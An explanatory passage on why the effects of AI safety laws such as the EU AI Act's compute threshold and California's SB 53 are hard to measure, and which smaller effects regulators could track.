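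Researchers often study a legal threshold by comparing cases just above it with cases just below. For the AI Act, with enough data, they could compare models trained with 0.9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which should be similar except for the extra duties. This would be difficult because most leading developers keep their compute secret and only a few dozen models were above the threshold in 2025. The Commission also accepts estimates that are off by as much as 30 percent, so a model recorded just below the threshold may really be above it. Developers can also choose which side to be on, and those that avoid the duties may differ in other ways from those that accept them.

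Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The number of known incidents rose in 2026, but models also became more capable, more people used them as agents, and companies came under pressure to disclose failures. A law that improved reporting would raise the number of known incidents even if the actual number stayed the same. Many large developers had promised to test their models and publish safety policies before any law required them to, so it is hard to separate the law's effect from what they would have done anyway.

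Smaller effects would be easier to measure. Regulators could record how often a required test led a developer to delay a release or add a safeguard, and how quickly companies reported incidents. They could also check whether models just below a threshold had the same problems. The Carnegie report describes producing evidence for later policies as a main purpose of SB 53, so the law should be judged partly on the evidence it produces.

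From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary of the critical safety incidents reported to it. The summary may contain little. A year with no reported incidents could mean that companies had been careful, that they had ignored the law, or that their failures fell outside its definitions, as the Hugging Face break-in did.
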